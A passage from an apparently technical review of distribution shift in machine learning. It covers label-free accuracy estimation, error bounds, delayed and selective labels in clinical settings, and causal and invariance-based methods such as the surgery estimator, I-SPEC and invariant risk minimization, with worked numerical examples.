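| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but its errors were large when the target contained new kinds of object, so a team that needs to know whether accuracy is 85% or 67% cannot rely on it in that case.

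Garg and colleagues also analyse a toy problem with one reliable feature and one that merely correlates with the label. ATC estimates accuracy correctly when only that correlation changes, but overestimates it when the target data lack the strongest values of the reliable feature.

### Agreement between models

When researchers plot many models' source accuracy against their target accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line, but drawing this line requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the rate at which two neural networks give the same prediction, which can be measured without labels, often follows nearly the same line when plotted the same way.

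Their method first measures the agreement of each pair of networks on source and target inputs. It transforms these rates by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which makes the relation straighter, and fits a slope a and an intercept b. It then applies the line to accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

With a = 0.85 and b = −0.2, a network with 95% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of 88%. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others. It needs at least three networks, but these can be copies saved during one training run. With such copies, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on a re-creation of CIFAR-10's test set and 3.6 points on one of ImageNet's.

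With independently trained networks, ALine-D was off by 1.3 points on satellite images and ATC by 1.5. On microscope images of cells, ALine-D was off by 0.3 points and ATC by 3.0. On tissue slides from different hospitals and on wildlife photographs, ALine-D was off by about 5 points and ATC by about 12. ATC did better on the ImageNet re-creation, where it was off by 1.1 points and ALine-D by 2.1.

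The agreement rates on those last two collections did not lie on a line, so a team could have seen without labels that the estimates were unreliable. ATC provides no such check. But the check uses only inputs and predictions, so reversing every label in the target data would leave the agreement rates and their fit to a line unchanged. The slopes for agreement and accuracy also match only for neural networks, not for random forests and other older kinds of model.

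Networks trained on the same data can also share a mistake. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong. Its method, FRAP, adds a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) as a reference. FRAP generally estimated accuracy better than the methods it was compared with. The added reference helps if the foundation model does not make the same mistakes.

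### A bound on the error

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be much too optimistic for one hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead compute an upper limit on the error rate. Like Detectron, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model f on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy of f and a critic h is

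Δ(f, h) = (rate of disagreement on target inputs) − (rate of disagreement on source inputs).

If h were the true labelling rule, disagreement with it would be error, and Δ would be exactly the increase in the error rate. Nobody knows the true rule in the target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic has at least as large a discrepancy, because the critic is trained to make f look bad and the true rule is not. With n_P source and n_Q target examples, the target error rate is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

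(source error rate) + Δ(f, h) + √[(n_P + 4n_Q) log(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)].

Suppose f has an 8% source error rate and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs, so the discrepancy is 22 points. With 5,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 1%, the last term adds 4.8 points, so the target error rate is at most about 35%. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of the tests, the last term exceeds 18 points.

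Across 11 image collections, the bound held for 99% of the shifts, although it was 15 points from the true accuracy on average. ATC was only 7 points off, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. A cautious team may prefer the bound, but it may be too loose for comparing two models.

The bound held for only 75% of shifts when developers had used domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure, because such training also removes the differences a critic needs to agree on one set of inputs and disagree on the other. The critic's discrepancy can therefore be too small.

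*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightened the bound. Where source and target inputs overlap, the original method pushes the critic to agree and disagree with f on similar inputs. Mishra and Liu give a target input less weight in the disagreement loss when a classifier finds that it resembles source inputs. In their tests this reduced the average gap from 15 to 12 points, but the bound held for only 93% of shifts, short of the 99% it is meant to guarantee. They also derive a version that allows the labelling rule to change, but it has an extra term that they cannot calculate without target labels. In practice they set this term to zero, assuming that source and target share one rule.

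### Recent estimators and the value of a few labels

Complex performance estimators are not reliably better than simple ones. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that simply averaging the model's confidence often beat more complex estimators on artificial data with covariate shift, though the ranking depended heavily on the case. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) introduced PAPE, an estimator for two-class models on tabular data, in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. Kivimäki (2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates in over 900 combinations of census data and models, but that its estimates are not guaranteed under concept shift or outside the support of the source data.

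Accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate. MOVAL, a method from *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), adjusts confidence separately for each class and combines several scores. In classification tests, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. For precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, the error was still 24 points, down from 27. The paper recommends checking the estimates on a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe.

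*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that a model's accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and approves the model only if the data reject that hypothesis. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", which is safer than treating the absence of an alarm as approval. The data are estimates of the probability that each prediction is correct, produced by a regression fitted to source labels. If those estimates are too high in the target, the test can approve a model whose accuracy has fallen too far. Pouget and colleagues therefore combine continuing quality checks with adjustments to the margin.

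A small random sample of labels is hard for any of these methods to match. If a model's accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen labelled cases is off by about 3 percentage points on average, whatever the kind of shift. MOVAL's average error in estimating accuracy is about the same, and ATC's error on new kinds of object is far larger. Label-free estimates are most useful when even 100 labels are too expensive or would come too late.

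### Population changes and pipeline faults

Recorded inputs can change even when the world has not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If users listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them are likely to cancel. If the software fails to match users with their listening records and enters zeros, recorded activity also falls, but the users are no more likely to cancel than before.

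Leest and colleagues use X for the true features and X* for the recorded ones. The population determines P(X, Y), and the data pipeline determines P(X*|X). A fault in the pipeline can therefore change P(Y|X*) even when P(Y|X) is stable, and a team that sees only X* will mistake the fault for a concept shift once it has labels.

The table gives the average errors of two standard estimators of the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, and those of assuming that the score had not changed. Importance weighting reweights labelled source rows to match the new inputs, which assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport pairs new rows with source rows and uses the source rows' labels, on the assumption that only the way the data were recorded changed.

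| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked when its assumption held. When both changes occurred, both estimators were worse than doing nothing.

The proposed remedy is to reproduce both changes on old data with known labels:

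1. Find the fault in the pipeline's own records, such as flags for failed matches, the age of stored data or the software version.
2. Inflict the same fault on the labelled data. If 60% of users' ages are now missing, delete ages at that rate and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the damaged rows to match the current population, using only features that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on these rows and score it against the known labels.

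Repeating the test with one fault left out estimates how much repairing that fault would help. Leest and colleagues simulated six kinds of fault in 15 datasets with real differences in population. For missing data in the subscriber dataset, the method's F1 estimates were off by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The method did best in most comparisons, but for missing data in a loan dataset, assuming no change gave the best F1 estimate.

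They then followed the subscriber model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, the most conspicuous fault was a failure to match user profiles. It affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. The test correctly showed that repairing a changed list of payment types would have gained the most.

In week 8 the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues could not establish why, and their reweighting did not reproduce the increase. The method assumes that P(X, Y) given the unaffected features is stable, so the impossibility argument still applies to it. Leest and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that engineers had correctly identified the faults. In a further test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as more of the faults went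 unidentified.

### Late and selective labels

In the subscriber example, labels take 37 days to arrive, so the fall in week 8 would not have shown up in measured accuracy until week 13 or 14. Some labels also arrive sooner than others, and the early ones are not typical. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers will eventually default. After six months, 40 have defaulted and 60 have repaid early. The default rate among settled loans is 40%, four times the true rate. For this reason, Leest and colleagues left the most recent loans out of their tests.

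A team can avoid this bias by scoring only groups of cases that have all had the full time to settle, though this means a longer delay. It can also use a faster substitute, such as a missed first payment, but it is then measuring how accurately the model predicts missed first payments.

Other labels never arrive. A lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital may test only the patients its model flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model flags 150 patients, of whom 60 are ill. If the hospital tests only those 150, every ill patient it finds was flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 60%.

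The standard remedy is to test some unflagged patients at random and weight each result by the inverse of that patient's chance of being tested. Testing 10% of the 850 unflagged patients finds four ill patients on average. Each counts as ten, which gives 40 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 60%. This requires 85 extra tests, and the estimate is noisy: finding two ill patients instead of four would raise it to 75%. The method also fails if doctors choose whom to test by signs that nobody recorded, because the chances of being tested are then unknown. For the lender, random testing means granting some loans that it expects not to be repaid.

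### Labels that the model has altered

When doctors act on a correct alert and prevent the predicted outcome, the alert can look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and that a model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. If nobody sees the alerts, 53% of them are correct and the model's error rate is 9%, from 70 false alarms and 20 missed cases. If doctors see the alerts, treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations, the records show only 20 correct alerts out of 150, or 13%, and an error rate of 15%.

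The model makes the same predictions as before, but its measured error rate has risen by 6 points. The risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with a tolerance of 5 points, would eventually raise an alarm. If doctors had ignored every alert, the error rate would not have risen. Waiting does not help, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

The hospital gets the cleanest measurement by running the model silently before doctors see its alerts. Patients don't benefit from the model during that time, and the result doesn't cover later shifts. To keep measuring, the hospital can withhold a random 10% of alerts. In the example, this affects 15 flagged patients, of whom eight would deteriorate without the alerts, compared with two with them. Six preventable deteriorations per 1,000 patients is a lot of harm for a small sample, and many hospitals would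 refuse to accept it.

A statistical adjustment can estimate how many treated patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and it doesn't require withholding alerts. If doctors treat two-thirds of the flagged patients with a certain kind of record, each untreated patient of that kind counts three times, to stand in for the treated ones. This requires some untreated patients of every kind, but doctors may treat all of the most seriously ill. The records must also contain everything relevant that guided the doctors' choice. If doctors leave some patients untreated because they look well, and nobody records this, the estimate will be too low.

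Another option is to count treatment as a sign that the patient was deteriorating. This counts the alerts for the 60 prevented cases as correct, but it also counts the 70 false alarms as correct, because doctors treated those patients too. The measured share of correct alerts would rise to 100%.

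## Predictors built to ignore what is expected to change

A hospital that cannot reliably measure a fall in accuracy can still try to prevent one. The proactive methods of Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University are meant to do this, and they require developers to list the expected changes beforehand. In their 2022 framework, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a study that used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within three years. For 68% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test was more predictive than the result. Order times depend on local policy and individual doctors' habits, so there is no reason to expect the pattern to hold at another hospital.

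Leaving order times out of the model is not always enough, because other features can depend on them. It can also waste information. Subbaswamy and Saria therefore draw a graph of how the data arise, mark the parts that may change, and work out from the graph what a model can safely use. Unlike methods that search several datasets for relationships that stay constant, their approach shows which changes the model is protected against.

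### Causal graphs and selection diagrams

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The variables with arrows into a variable V are its parents, and the mechanism of V is the distribution P(V | parents of V). Multiplying all the mechanisms gives the joint distribution.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of diagnosing lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Smoking (K) causes lung cancer. It also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. The arrows are therefore K → T, K → A, T → C and A → C, and

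P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) P(T|K) P(A|K) P(C|T, A).

The records in this example do not include smoking, so it is an unobserved common cause of cancer and aspirin use. Analysts often replace such a variable with a double-headed arrow, A ↔ T, which lets them allow for a common cause even when they do not know what it is.

A selection diagram adds a node S with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between settings. Pearl and Bareinboim introduced these diagrams in 2011 to decide whether the results of an experiment carry over to another population. For example, hospitals have different policies for prescribing aspirin (A) to smokers (K), so P(A|K) is an unstable mechanism and the diagram contains S → A. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) point out in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that leaving out a selection node is also an assumption. An analyst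 who adds only S → A assumes that aspirin relieves pain equally well at every hospital, that smoking is equally dangerous, and that the same proportion of patients smoke.

One of their examples shows why data cannot replace the diagram. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment helps 10% of people in one group and 20% in another. The groups are equally large there, so the overall effect is 15%. In New York, 80% of people belong to the second group. If the groups are age groups, the effect in New York is 18%. Suppose instead the groups are levels of language skill, which depend on age but do not affect the treatment or the outcome. If the two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how skill relates to age, the effect in New York is still 15%. The recorded data can be identical in both cases.

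The 2022 framework marks arrows instead of variables. An arrow is an unstable edge if its effect may differ between settings. If a variable's whole mechanism may change, every arrow into it is unstable, but an analyst can also mark a single arrow. In the pneumonia study, for example, the arrow from the hospital department to the image's appearance is unstable because departments have different machines and protocols.

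### When a predictor is stable

A predictor is stable if the relation between its inputs and the label is the same in every setting that the marked changes could produce. To check for stability, an analyst looks for active paths, the paths in the graph along which two variables can be statistically related. A path through a common cause or an intermediate variable is active unless that variable is one of the model's inputs. But a path on which two arrows meet at a variable is active only if that variable, or something it affects, is an input. For instance, cancer and aspirin both affect pain. Among patients without pain, those who take aspirin are more likely to have cancer, because the aspirin may be hiding the pain.

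Subbaswamy and colleagues state that a predictor is stable if the label's own mechanism is stable and no active path from the predictor's inputs to the label contains an unstable edge. A model that predicts cancer (T) from aspirin (A) and pain does not meet these conditions. Smoking (K) is not an input, so the path A ← K → T is active, and that path contains the unstable edge K → A. If the hospital recorded smoking, adding it to the inputs would block the path and make the predictor stable.

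Read literally, the condition misses some shifts. Suppose age affects cancer risk, a model ignores age, and the new hospital has older patients. The cancer rate is higher there, even though age has the same effect on cancer and no input has an unstable path to the label. The paper's proof relies on a stricter condition that covers this case: the label must be independent of every selection node, given the inputs.

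### Dropping features

The simplest way to get a stable predictor is to drop features until no active unstable path remains. In the cancer example, this means dropping aspirin because of A ← K → T and then pain because of C ← A ← K → T, which leaves no features.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this drawback. Suppose 30% of patients smoke, and lung cancer affects 20% of smokers and 5% of other patients, or 9.5% of all patients. Among patients with cancer, 80% of those who do not take aspirin have chest pain, compared with 40% of those who do. Among patients without cancer, these rates are 20% and 10%. The first hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of other patients, while the second gives it to 10% of smokers and 80% of other patients.

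A patient with pain who takes aspirin has a 44% chance of cancer at the first hospital, where taking aspirin suggests that the patient smokes, and a 20% chance at the second. Dropping only aspirin from the model does not remove the difference, because a patient with pain has a 26% chance at the first hospital and a 33% chance at the second. The only stable choice is to predict 9.5% for everyone.

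A clear advantage of this first level of protection is that developers can always fit the model to source data, because a model of the label given some of the features is an ordinary predictive model.

### The surgery estimator

The second level removes the unstable mechanism and keeps the variable. Causal researchers write do(A) for an intervention that sets A directly, whatever its usual causes. The surgery estimator imagines that someone set each patient's aspirin use to the value in the records, so that the doctor's policy played no part. This deletes P(A|K) from the joint distribution. Summing over the unrecorded smoking then gives

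P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ Σ_K P(K) P(T|K) P(C|T, A) = P(T) P(C|T, A).

For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, the product is 0.095 × 0.4 = 0.038 with cancer and 0.905 × 0.1 = 0.0905 without it. The predicted chance of cancer is 0.038/(0.038 + 0.0905), or about 30%. Neither factor depends on the prescription policy, so the prediction is the same at both hospitals. Doctors would find the same chance of cancer among such patients in a hospital that gave out aspirin by coin toss.

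The surgery estimator still uses the effect of aspirin on pain. For patients without pain, it predicts a 6.5% chance of cancer for those who take aspirin and 2.6% for those who do not.

The 30% prediction is stable, but it is wrong at both hospitals, where the correct figures are 44% and 20%. The table gives the mean squared error over all patients in this example for predictors fitted at the first hospital with unlimited data.

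| Predictor | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model of aspirin and pain | 0.0747 | 0.0832 |
| No features | 0.0860 | 0.0860 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.0776 | 0.0736 |

The surgery estimator does slightly worse than the ordinary model at the first hospital and clearly better at the second. It beats the prediction without features at both.

For other graphs, Subbaswamy and colleagues find the estimator by a search:

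1. Draw the graph and mark the unstable mechanisms. The recorded variables that these mechanisms generate form the set M.
2. For every subset Z of the remaining features, use the ID algorithm, an existing procedure for causal graphs, to find whether the source distribution determines P(T | Z, do(M)), and by what formula.
3. Do the same with an intervention on the label as well, which deletes the label's own mechanism.
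4. Fit each formula to source data, rescale the results so that the probabilities sum to 1, and measure the loss on held-out source data.
5. Return the predictor with the lowest loss, or report failure if there is no formula.

The search is sound, meaning that every predictor it returns is stable. It is also complete, meaning that if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. Both guarantees depend on the graph being correct. Surgery succeeds wherever feature dropping does, and in some cases where feature dropping fails. But the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million.

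The third step is needed when the label's mechanism is unstable, for example if smoking is more dangerous in some places than in others. No selection of features is stable in that case, so surgery uses P(C|T, A) alone. For the patient with pain who takes aspirin, it predicts a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, chance of cancer. This assumes in effect that half of all patients have cancer. The result may help to rank patients, but it is not a usable probability without the local cancer rate.

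### Simulations and bicycle hire

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin example with numerical variables and varied how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. Ordinary regression did best near the training settings, but its error grew quickly farther from them. The surgery estimator's error stayed low throughout.

They then tested the method on 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-hire scheme, predicting the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, wind and humidity. For each of two years, they trained models on three seasons and tested them on the fourth. Nobody knows the true graph for these data, so they assumed that the mechanisms of temperature, wind and humidity change with the season, and that unrecorded factors related to time affect both the weather and the rentals.

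The table gives the mean squared errors. Anchor regression, the main competitor, protects against shifts up to a size chosen in advance.

| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
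| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight cases. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this competitive, and note that it tended to beat ordinary regression in the seasons where ordinary regression did badly. It did so in three of those four seasons, but in the fourth its error of 54.8 was the highest of any method in any season, even though the method is meant to prevent large failures. Its average error was also slightly higher than that of ordinary regression, at 34.7 against 33.9. The assumed graph may be wrong, or the linear equations may fit badly, but we cannot tell which from this experiment.

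### Counterfactual features

The third level asks what a feature's value would have been under different circumstances. Subbaswamy and Saria introduced this approach in 2018 as counterfactual normalization. In their example, a hospital screens for meningitis, which lowers blood pressure. Beta blockers also lower it, and the policy for prescribing them to smokers differs between hospitals. The method estimates each patient's blood pressure without the drug. It fits an equation such as

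blood pressure = a + b × meningitis + c × drug + noise

to source data, and then subtracts c × drug from each patient's measurement. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points, a treated patient with a reading of 95 gets an adjusted value of 110. The adjustment does not require knowing whether the patient has meningitis.

Counterfactual normalization assumes that a feature's causes have separate effects that add up. It also works only if the unstable path enters the feature through a recorded cause, because it can't subtract the effect of an unrecorded one.

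In a simulation of two hospitals, a chronic condition was positively related to the disease at the first and negatively at the second. An ordinary model's AUROC fell from 0.95 at the first hospital to 0.80 at the second, while the adjusted model scored 0.96 and 0.97. Adding the unadjusted features back to the adjusted model gave 0.97 and 0.92. The adjusted model did well at both hospitals because the estimated adjustments were accurate. When the researchers added large errors to them, it did worse at the second hospital than the model that also used the unadjusted features.

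They also tested the method on real records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects blood clotting. To create a shift, they removed most of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when cases are rare. The ordinary model scored 0.45 on data with the same bias as the training data and 0.24 on unbiased data. The adjusted model did worse on the biased data, scoring 0.38, but better on the unbiased data, scoring 0.30.

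The three levels compare as follows.

| Level | What it keeps | What it discards | What it assumes besides the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping features | Features without an active unstable path | All other features, with any stable information in them | Nothing further |
| Intervening | The effects of the changeable variables | Every influence on those variables, including stable ones | The source data determine the result |
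| Counterfactuals | Everything except the unstable edges | The unstable edges | The result can be estimated, which usually requires knowing the form of the equations |

Any stable predictor from the first level can also be written as one from the second, and any from the second as one from the third, which is counterfactual. So if no stable counterfactual predictor exists, the first two levels have no stable predictor either. But counterfactual assumptions are harder to check. An experiment can show how patients do on average without a drug, but not what a particular treated patient's blood pressure would have been without it.

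### Worst case against average in the sepsis study

Counterfactuals can also replace an unstable mechanism with a chosen one. In 2022 Subbaswamy and colleagues used this to look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. They showed that, for classification with a bounded loss, training in one of the possible settings produces that predictor. The surgery estimator corresponds to training in a setting where the changeable variable is uniformly distributed, which is not always the best one.

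Because nobody knows the ideal setting beforehand, training alternates between changing the imagined mechanism to increase the current model's loss and changing the model to reduce that loss.

The researchers tested all three levels on 278,947 visits that began in a hospital's emergency department, about 2% of which involved sepsis. The features were age, gender, vital signs, lactate test results, and whether a doctor had ordered the lactate test. Doctors ordered it in 11% of visits, and an order was itself a sign of sepsis. The researchers simulated 100 ordering policies by reweighting the same patients in the test set. The policies ranged from strongly favouring lactate tests for patients with sepsis to strongly favouring them for patients without it.

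The first-level model left out everything related to the lactate test. For the second level, the researchers weighted each training patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of that patient's order status, to imitate a hospital that orders tests at random. For the third, they used the alternating procedure.

Once ordering differed enough from the training data, all three stable models beat an ordinary one. The researchers scored the models by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The counterfactual model had the lowest worst-case error and nearly the same error under every policy. But its worst case was only slightly better than that of the surgery estimator, whose error fell noticeably under some policies. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the surgery estimator might be preferable on average. Under logarithmic loss, which penalises confident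 mistakes more heavily, the counterfactual model did worse than the surgery estimator throughout.

The aspirin example shows a similar conflict between surgery and the ordinary model. Surgery has the lower worst-case error, 0.0776 against 0.0832. But if fewer than about 23% of hospitals follow the second policy, the ordinary model has the lower average error. A developer who wants the lowest average error therefore needs to know roughly how common each policy is, which the causal graph does not show.

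The sepsis study is a good test of the theory but a weak test of how the models would perform at another hospital. The researchers changed only the ordering policy, exactly as their graph allowed, and kept the patients and their measurements the same, whereas real hospitals also differ in ways the graph leaves out.

### If nobody knows the graph

Developers rarely know the full causal graph, which Subbaswamy and colleagues call the main limitation of their framework. One missing or reversed arrow can make an unstable predictor look stable, and the risk of such a mistake grows with the number of variables.

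Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) respond by learning as much of the graph as possible from data. Their method, *I-SPEC*, pools data from several hospitals, includes the hospital as a variable, and tests which variables are independent of each other given others. These tests usually leave the direction of some arrows undecided, so I-SPEC accepts a predictor only if it is stable in every graph that fits the results. The method still assumes that independences in the data reflect missing arrows and not effects that happen to cancel out.

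Subbaswamy and Saria used I-SPEC to predict deaths among 24,787 intensive-care patients at three hospitals. They added an artificial variable for the time of day of laboratory tests. Deaths were associated with morning tests at the first hospital, unrelated to test time at the second, and associated with night tests at the third. The learned graph suggested that the mechanisms of up to 12 variables differed between the hospitals. The researchers chose to protect the model against changes in only two of them, test time and type of admission, arguing that changes in physiology can be clinically meaningful and should affect the predictions.

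The table gives the median AUROC of models trained at the first hospital.

| Model | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protection against all 12 possible changes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protection against two changes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Protecting against every change made the model perform much worse. The model protected against two changes did better than the unprotected one at the new hospitals, but only by 0.01 and 0.02, even though the researchers had built in the reversal at the third hospital. They had also learned the graph from data from all three hospitals, so the second and third were not entirely new to the method. I-SPEC therefore reduces the need to know the graph in advance, but someone still has to decide which changes to protect against.

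For linear models, *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a graph. It uses the differences between two training settings to get predictions that are stable under a broad class of changes, and requires only that the training variables have finite variances. Interpreting the result causally requires further assumptions.

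### If the data do not determine the answer

Even a correct graph may not be enough. Suppose an unrecorded illness in the aspirin example both causes chest pain and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. The relation between aspirin and pain in the source data then combines the effects of the drug and the illness. Different strengths of the drug effect fit the same data, so the data cannot determine P(T | C, do(A)), however many patients the hospital records. The search for a surgery estimator would find only the 9.5% average.

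*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes calculating an upper bound on a predictor's risk in such cases. The method searches all causal models that fit both the source data and the selection diagram for the one in which the predictor has the highest risk. A second procedure adds data from this worst-case model to a collection, retrains the predictor to do well on the whole collection, and repeats until the bound stops rising.

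In one of their invented examples, a classifier that relied partly on an unstable feature had error rates of 1% and 4% in two source settings but 49% in a target. In the worst target consistent with the diagram, its error rate was about 90%. A classifier that used only the direct causes of the label had an error rate of 20% in every setting. Another used only an effect of the label, produced by a stable mechanism, and its error rate was at most 5%. The retraining procedure produced the same rule as this last classifier, so the best stable predictor need not use causes of the label.

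### Which stable predictor to choose

A third objection is that stable predictors are less accurate near the source, as tests of surgery, counterfactual normalization and I-SPEC all showed. Subbaswamy and Saria accept this, but argue that protection against changes of any size is worth the lost accuracy where failures are dangerous and nobody can say how large the changes will be. Their argument is reasonable for a model that a company will sell to hundreds of hospitals, but weaker for one that a single hospital will use and can retrain.

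The surgery method chooses the stable predictor with the lowest loss on held-out source data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) object in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that a low loss in the source does not imply a low loss in the worst target. They prove that a predictor using all the stable features can have a higher worst-case risk than one using none of them. The 2019 paper describes the surgery estimator as the optimal stable predictor, but its search only ensures the lowest loss in the source. The paper proves worst-case optimality in two special cases, neither of which covers the aspirin example: when the formula reduces to an ordinary conditional probability, and when the predictions do not depend on the changeable variables.

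Liu and colleagues instead estimate the worst-case risk of each set of stable features by searching for the most damaging mechanism, and choose the set with the lowest such risk. They tested this on 757 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease, using brain scans, demographic data and a genetic marker to predict how well patients managed everyday activities. They divided the patients into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three, and repeated this three times with different groups.

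The highest mean squared error in any test group averaged 1.40 for an ordinary model, 1.07 for the surgery estimator and 0.89 for the new method. Sets of features with a lower loss in the source tended to have a higher worst-case error, which supports the objection. But the surgery estimator still did better than the other eight existing methods in the comparison, and the researchers who found this had no stake in it. The new method also made the search practical by skipping sets that must have the same risk, which cut the computing time from an estimated 6.4 years to 42 hours.

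### Images and text

All these methods work with named variables such as aspirin use or test time. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel represents the hospital's equipment, so an analyst cannot simply drop or adjust the unstable part.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) builds on a result by Veitch and colleagues (2021) for data from several sources with different label frequencies. The result requires the prediction f(X) to be independent of the source Z once the label Y is known. The frequency of each prediction then depends only on the model's confusion matrix and the overall label frequencies, as it does under label shift, and not separately on P(Y|Z), the frequency of each label in each source. If the sources are hospitals, the model has the same sensitivity and specificity at all of them. Developers who know which source each example came from can encourage this independence during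 training by penalising differences between the sources among examples with the same label. A pneumonia network that met this condition could not have raised its pooled score by recognising Mount Sinai's images, because its scores for healthy patients would have had the same distribution there as at NIH.

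## Whether invariance improves accuracy in new settings

The surgery estimator needs a causal graph and a list of expected changes. Other methods search data from several settings for a relation between inputs and label that holds in all of them, on the assumption that it will also hold in a new setting. Researchers call this problem domain generalization and each setting a domain. They usually compare these methods with ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the examples and minimises the average loss.

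### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. If the settings differ in any way except in the label's own mechanism, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes is the same everywhere. Their method looks for sets of features with this property:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether one linear regression, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors, fits all the settings.
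2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the features that appear in every subset kept.

If {smoking} and {smoking, age} pass and nothing else does, the method returns smoking. With tests at the 5% level, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, every feature returned is a true cause. But if the settings barely differ, many subsets pass, and the method returns nothing if they have no feature in common. The guarantee fails if the data leave out a direct cause, or if the label's mechanism changes between settings.

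### Invariant risk minimization

A search over subsets needs named features, so it does not work for images. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one collection of images stand in pastures and 90% in another, the link between cows and green changes from one collection to the other, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same.

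Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄ in every training setting e,

where R_e is the risk in setting e. The same classifier must therefore be the best one in every setting. This is too hard to solve directly, so in practice Φ(x) becomes the model's whole output, and training minimises

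Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ [d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]² }.

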